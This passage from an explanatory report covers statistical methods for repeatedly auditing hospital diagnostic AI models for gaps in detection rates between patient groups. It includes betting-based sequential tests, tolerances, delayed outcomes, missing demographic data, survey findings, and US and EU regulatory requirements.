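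Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides. If a clinician only glances at an X-ray after the software has read it, the hospital doesn't know how often the clinician catches a serious mistake. An auditor can measure this for each group by comparing the model's errors with those that remain after review.

### Checking each update

A new version of a model needs a new audit, even if the manufacturer did not need fresh approval for the change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA, then make the changes it covers without submitting a new marketing application for each one. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes the planned changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. That assessment need not include patients from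 any particular hospital.

Hospitals can check an update with fairly few patients by running both versions on the same ones. Suppose the old version finds 84 of 100 ill patients in group B. The new one misses 8 of those 84 but finds 2 of the other 16, for a total of 78. Because only 10 patients have different results, the standard error of the 6-point drop is about 3.1 points. It would be 5.5 points if the hospital tested each version on a separate group of 100 ill patients.

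If the old version's alerts changed those patients' treatment, their recorded outcomes may bias the paired comparison toward one version. The hospital can use the comparison as an early check, then run the new version alongside the old one without showing its alerts to clinicians.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose a model has no gap at all, and the hospital tests for one every month at the 5% significance level, using new patients each time. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly raising no alarm. After 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

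1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the hospital instead adds each month's patients to the earlier ones and retests the total, the tests overlap and the chance is about 25%. That is still five times the intended rate, and it keeps rising as the tests continue.

The Bonferroni correction works here too. With 20 planned tests, each gets a significance level of 0.25%, and a gap must exceed about 3 standard errors to count. With 100 ill patients per group, that is about 15 points. If the number of tests isn't known in advance, the hospital can use a level of 2.5% for the first test and halve it for each later one. By the tenth test, a gap must exceed 4 standard errors, or about 20 points, to count.

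### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets an auditor check after every patient without this loss of control. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the model is fair.

To test equal opportunity, each round uses one ill patient from each group. Let Ŷ_A and Ŷ_B be 1 if the model flags that group's patient and 0 if it does not. The auditor first chooses a bet λ between −1 and 1, then looks at the predictions and updates the wealth:

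new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B)]

A positive λ is a bet that the model detects more illness in A, and a negative λ is a bet that it detects more in B. The auditor declares the model unfair if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the wealth must reach 20.

Here are six rounds with λ fixed at 0.5.

| Round | Patient from A | Patient from B | Multiply by | Wealth |
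|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found | Found | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Found | Missed | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Found | Found | 1 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Missed | Found | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Found | Missed | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 6 | Found | Missed | 1.5 | 1.69 |

The evidence against the model is still weak. It would take seven more rounds like the last one, in a row, to pass 20.

If the two true positive rates are equal, "found in A, missed in B" is as likely as the reverse. The expected multiplier is 1, whatever the bet, so the auditor's expected wealth stays at 1. If the auditor stopped on reaching a wealth of 20 and had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting there, the expected wealth would be above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the results.

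Better bets make the test faster. If the model finds 85% of ill patients in A and 75% in B, the best fixed bet, λ, is about 0.31, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 190 rounds. The auditor does not know those rates in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts λ after each round based on past results.

"Auditing Fairness by Betting" compares its betting method with repeated conventional tests on data about credit, income and health insurance, none of it from a hospital. In the few cases where uncorrected repeated tests detected unfairness sooner than betting, their false alarm rate was above 50%. Halving the significance level with each test generally corrected the false alarm rate but made the tests slower than betting.

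Chugg and colleagues prove that if a gap opens later and then stays above some minimum size, the test will still eventually detect it, after a delay similar to that of a newly started test. There is no such guarantee if the gap closes again. An auditor with a fixed bet could lose most of the wealth while the model is fair. With λ at 0.5 and both rates at 85%, the wealth typically falls to about 0.03 after 100 rounds. Adjusting the bets reduces this loss because the algorithm bets little when it has seen no difference.

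A hospital using this test must choose patients independently of the model's predictions. If it checks every flagged patient for illness but only a quarter of the unflagged ones, the test will overrepresent ill patients the model flagged. The simplest solution is to use only a random quarter of the flagged patients too, although this discards data.

### Building in a tolerance

Few hospitals would withdraw a model over a gap of half a point. Chugg and colleagues allow for a tolerance ε by playing two games, one for each direction of the gap. In the first, the multiplier is 1 + λ(Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B − ε), with λ positive, so the auditor makes money on average only if A's advantage is larger than ε. The second swaps A and B. Because either game can raise a false alarm, the target in each rises from 20 to 40.

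Allowing a tolerance makes the test much slower. With true rates of 85% and 75% and a tolerance of 5 points, reaching 40 typically takes about 930 rounds, even with the best fixed bet. A hospital with 100 ill patients per group each year would need about nine years, compared with two years without the tolerance.

Failing to reach the target does not show that the model is fair, just as a non-significant result does not in an ordinary test. To support a claim of fairness, an auditor can reverse the bets so that the wealth grows when the gap is smaller than the tolerance:

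new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(ε − (Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B))], with λ positive

The model passes when the wealth in this game and in its mirror image has reached 20. If both true rates are 85% and the tolerance is 5 points, each game typically takes about 620 rounds. A pass applies to the patients seen so far, so the hospital should restart both games from a wealth of 1 after every model update, and perhaps once a year as well. Each restart brings a new 5% risk of error.

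*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a different sequential test that can end in either a pass or a violation. After each case, the auditor compares how well the results fit the best explanation with a gap above the tolerance and the best explanation with a gap within it. The audit stops when one explanation fits much better, or when the auditor runs out of cases.

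Suppose the model has found 85 of 100 ill patients in group A and 75 of 100 in group B, and the audit tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the groups' true detection rates. These results are only about 1.5 times as likely under the best-fitting rates that exceed the tolerance as under the best-fitting rates within it. If the model found the same percentages among 1,000 ill patients per group, the results would be about 50 times as likely.

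Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits were often inconclusive when the true gap was close to the tolerance. Equal opportunity audits needed more data than demographic parity audits. Using the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions sometimes shortened an audit, but not reliably for equal opportunity. They drew cases from a fixed held-out set rather than from a live service. They do not claim exact error guarantees for their stopping rule, so a betting-based audit is the better choice for a hospital that needs a guaranteed false alarm rate.

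### Late outcomes, small groups and missing records

Some outcomes take years to appear. If a model predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within two years, an auditor won't have full results for patients seen in January 2026 until January 2028. An auditor who counts only the cancers known so far will usually overestimate the share the model catches, because patients it flags get follow-up tests sooner than patients it misses.

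Delays in finding missed cases can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients with cancer, and the model flags 80 in each. After three months, doctors have confirmed all the flagged cancers and found 10 of the 20 missed ones in A, but only 2 of the 20 in B, whose patients have more trouble getting appointments. The model then appears to detect 80/90, or 89%, in A and 80/82, or 98%, in B, although it detects 80% in both. To avoid this, the auditor should compare patients only after the same follow-up period, long enough for doctors to find most missed cases in both groups. In the meantime, the hospital can watch for sudden changes in each group's flagging rate or in how often inputs are missing. Such changes can prompt an investigation but do not measure missed illness.

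Hospitals can pool patients to study small groups. If ten hospitals each have 20 ill patients from group B, the pooled audit has 200. The hospitals need to use the same model version and threshold and define the illness in the same way. Pooling can hide a problem at one hospital. If all ten contribute equal numbers of patients, and one has a 30-point gap between groups while the other nine have none, the pooled gap is 3 points.

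Missing demographic records are harder to deal with. Suppose a model detected illness in 85 of 100 ill patients recorded as group A and 84 of 100 recorded as group B. It also detected illness in 24 of 40 ill patients whose group was not recorded. If those 24 were all in A and the 16 missed patients were all in B, the true detection rate would be 15 points lower for B than for A. If the 24 were in B and the 16 in A, it would be 14 points lower for A. Both extremes are unlikely, but the 1-point gap among patients whose group was recorded is not enough to certify the model.

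The low 60% detection rate among patients whose group is unrecorded is a reason to investigate. The hospital could ask those patients which group they belong to, and should report their results separately until it knows. The FDA draft asks manufacturers who lack demographic data to explain why they lack it and how they have controlled the resulting risks.

### What hospitals do now

Published results from repeated fairness audits in hospitals are rare. The closest examples are the BEACON pilot in Bern and the audit of CHARTwatch in Toronto, described earlier. Both compared groups of local patients, but neither publication shows a hospital detecting a lasting gap, correcting it and confirming on new patients that the correction worked.

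Research on debiasing has the same gap. Tseng and colleagues rated 11 of the 16 studies in their review as preliminary technical evidence and the other five as clinical validation. None qualified as clinical implementation, which required a prospective evaluation or use in actual care.

A survey study in *Health Affairs* led by Paige Nong found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, Healthcare Dive reports. Of these, 61% said they had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. About 79% of the hospitals with models got some from the company that supplies their electronic health records, according to MedTech Dive.

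The study used 2023 data, and the 44% appears to count hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for bias. In the next year's survey, that share was 57%, and another 17% evaluated some or a few. About a fifth of hospitals did not know whether they evaluated models for bias. The answers do not show how many patients the hospitals examined, whether they looked for missed illness, or what they found. A hospital could answer yes after a single comparison of overall accuracy between men and women.

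ECRI may eventually provide better evidence. ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. At the November talk, Schabacker said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the evaluation framework, but gave no timetable. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. These reports can reveal individual failures, but finding a difference in detection rates requires counting the patients in each group.

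### What the rules require

In the United States, no general rule requires hospitals to run the kind of audit described here. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates only some health care AI as medical devices. For those devices, the FDA's draft guidance suggests that testing at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and it recommends a plan to monitor performance after sale.

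These are recommendations, and the guidance is still a draft. According to the guidance, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) process, where a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency may require monitoring for a new type of device.

Manufacturers must by law report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a gap between groups in missed diagnoses may never produce an event that anyone recognizes as reportable. In 2025 the FDA requested comment on what should trigger closer evaluation and how organizations respond when performance declines, but the request set no policy. In August, the FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper to gather views on the monitoring of devices that use generative AI.

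The US health department issued its non-discrimination rule under the Affordable Care Act in 2024. The rule applies to hospitals and other health providers that receive federal health funding, and Section 92.210 prohibits them from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. They had to comply with these two duties by May 2025.

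The rule does not specify an audit method or a maximum gap. A debiased model that applies a different threshold to each race uses race as an input, so the hospital would have to identify the model and address the risk. The duty to identify tools may not cover an X-ray model that infers race from the image instead of receiving race as an input, but the general ban on discrimination still applies.

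The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for biases that could harm people, and monitor the system after sale. Their data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on and take account of the setting. Hospitals that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups.

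These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as systems for triaging emergency patients, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, including medical devices.

### Cost, small hospitals and biased local labels

Repeated audits are expensive mainly because somebody has to examine patients the model did not flag. In the earlier example, a hospital examined 425 such patients in group B. Examining as many in group A brings the total to 850. If each examination takes a specialist 10 minutes, one audit takes about 140 hours. Some patients would also need scans or blood tests that their doctors had not planned, which have their own costs and risks.

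A hospital can save money by auditing less often. One audit a year with enough patients is more informative than twelve that are each too small to be conclusive, provided the hospital also checks every update and investigates sudden changes. Leaving out the unflagged patients would also save money, but the hospital would lose its only source of information about illnesses the model missed.

Local audits are hardest for hospitals with the least money. In Nong's study, hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or had developed the models themselves. Nong told the University of Minnesota that poorer hospitals often buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. A rule requiring every hospital to run its own audits could lead some small hospitals to give up useful tools.

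Money alone would not solve the problem, because some hospitals have too few patients. A rural hospital with 10 ill patients per group each year could measure the gap only to within about 32 points either way, even with perfect labels. Such hospitals need to pool their data through a health system, a regional network or an organization like ECRI. The manufacturer could also pool data from its customers, but it has an interest in the result, so someone independent should choose the patients and hold the labels.

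A more fundamental objection is that local labels may repeat the hospital's own bias. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts admission to intensive care. If a hospital is biased in whom it admits, its admission records are a biased standard for judging the model. Suppose it admits 90% of the patients in group A who need intensive care but only 70% of those in group B. A model that predicts admissions perfectly will reproduce this gap and still pass every audit against those records.

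Drukker and colleagues recommend carefully reviewing how each hospital manages its patients. Doctors from elsewhere could judge a random sample of cases without knowing the patient's group or whether the hospital admitted them. The notes they read may still record group B's symptoms less fully. But if the sample includes patients who were not admitted, it can reveal that the hospital is turning away more of group B's patients who need intensive care. Repeating audits against the admission records cannot reveal this.
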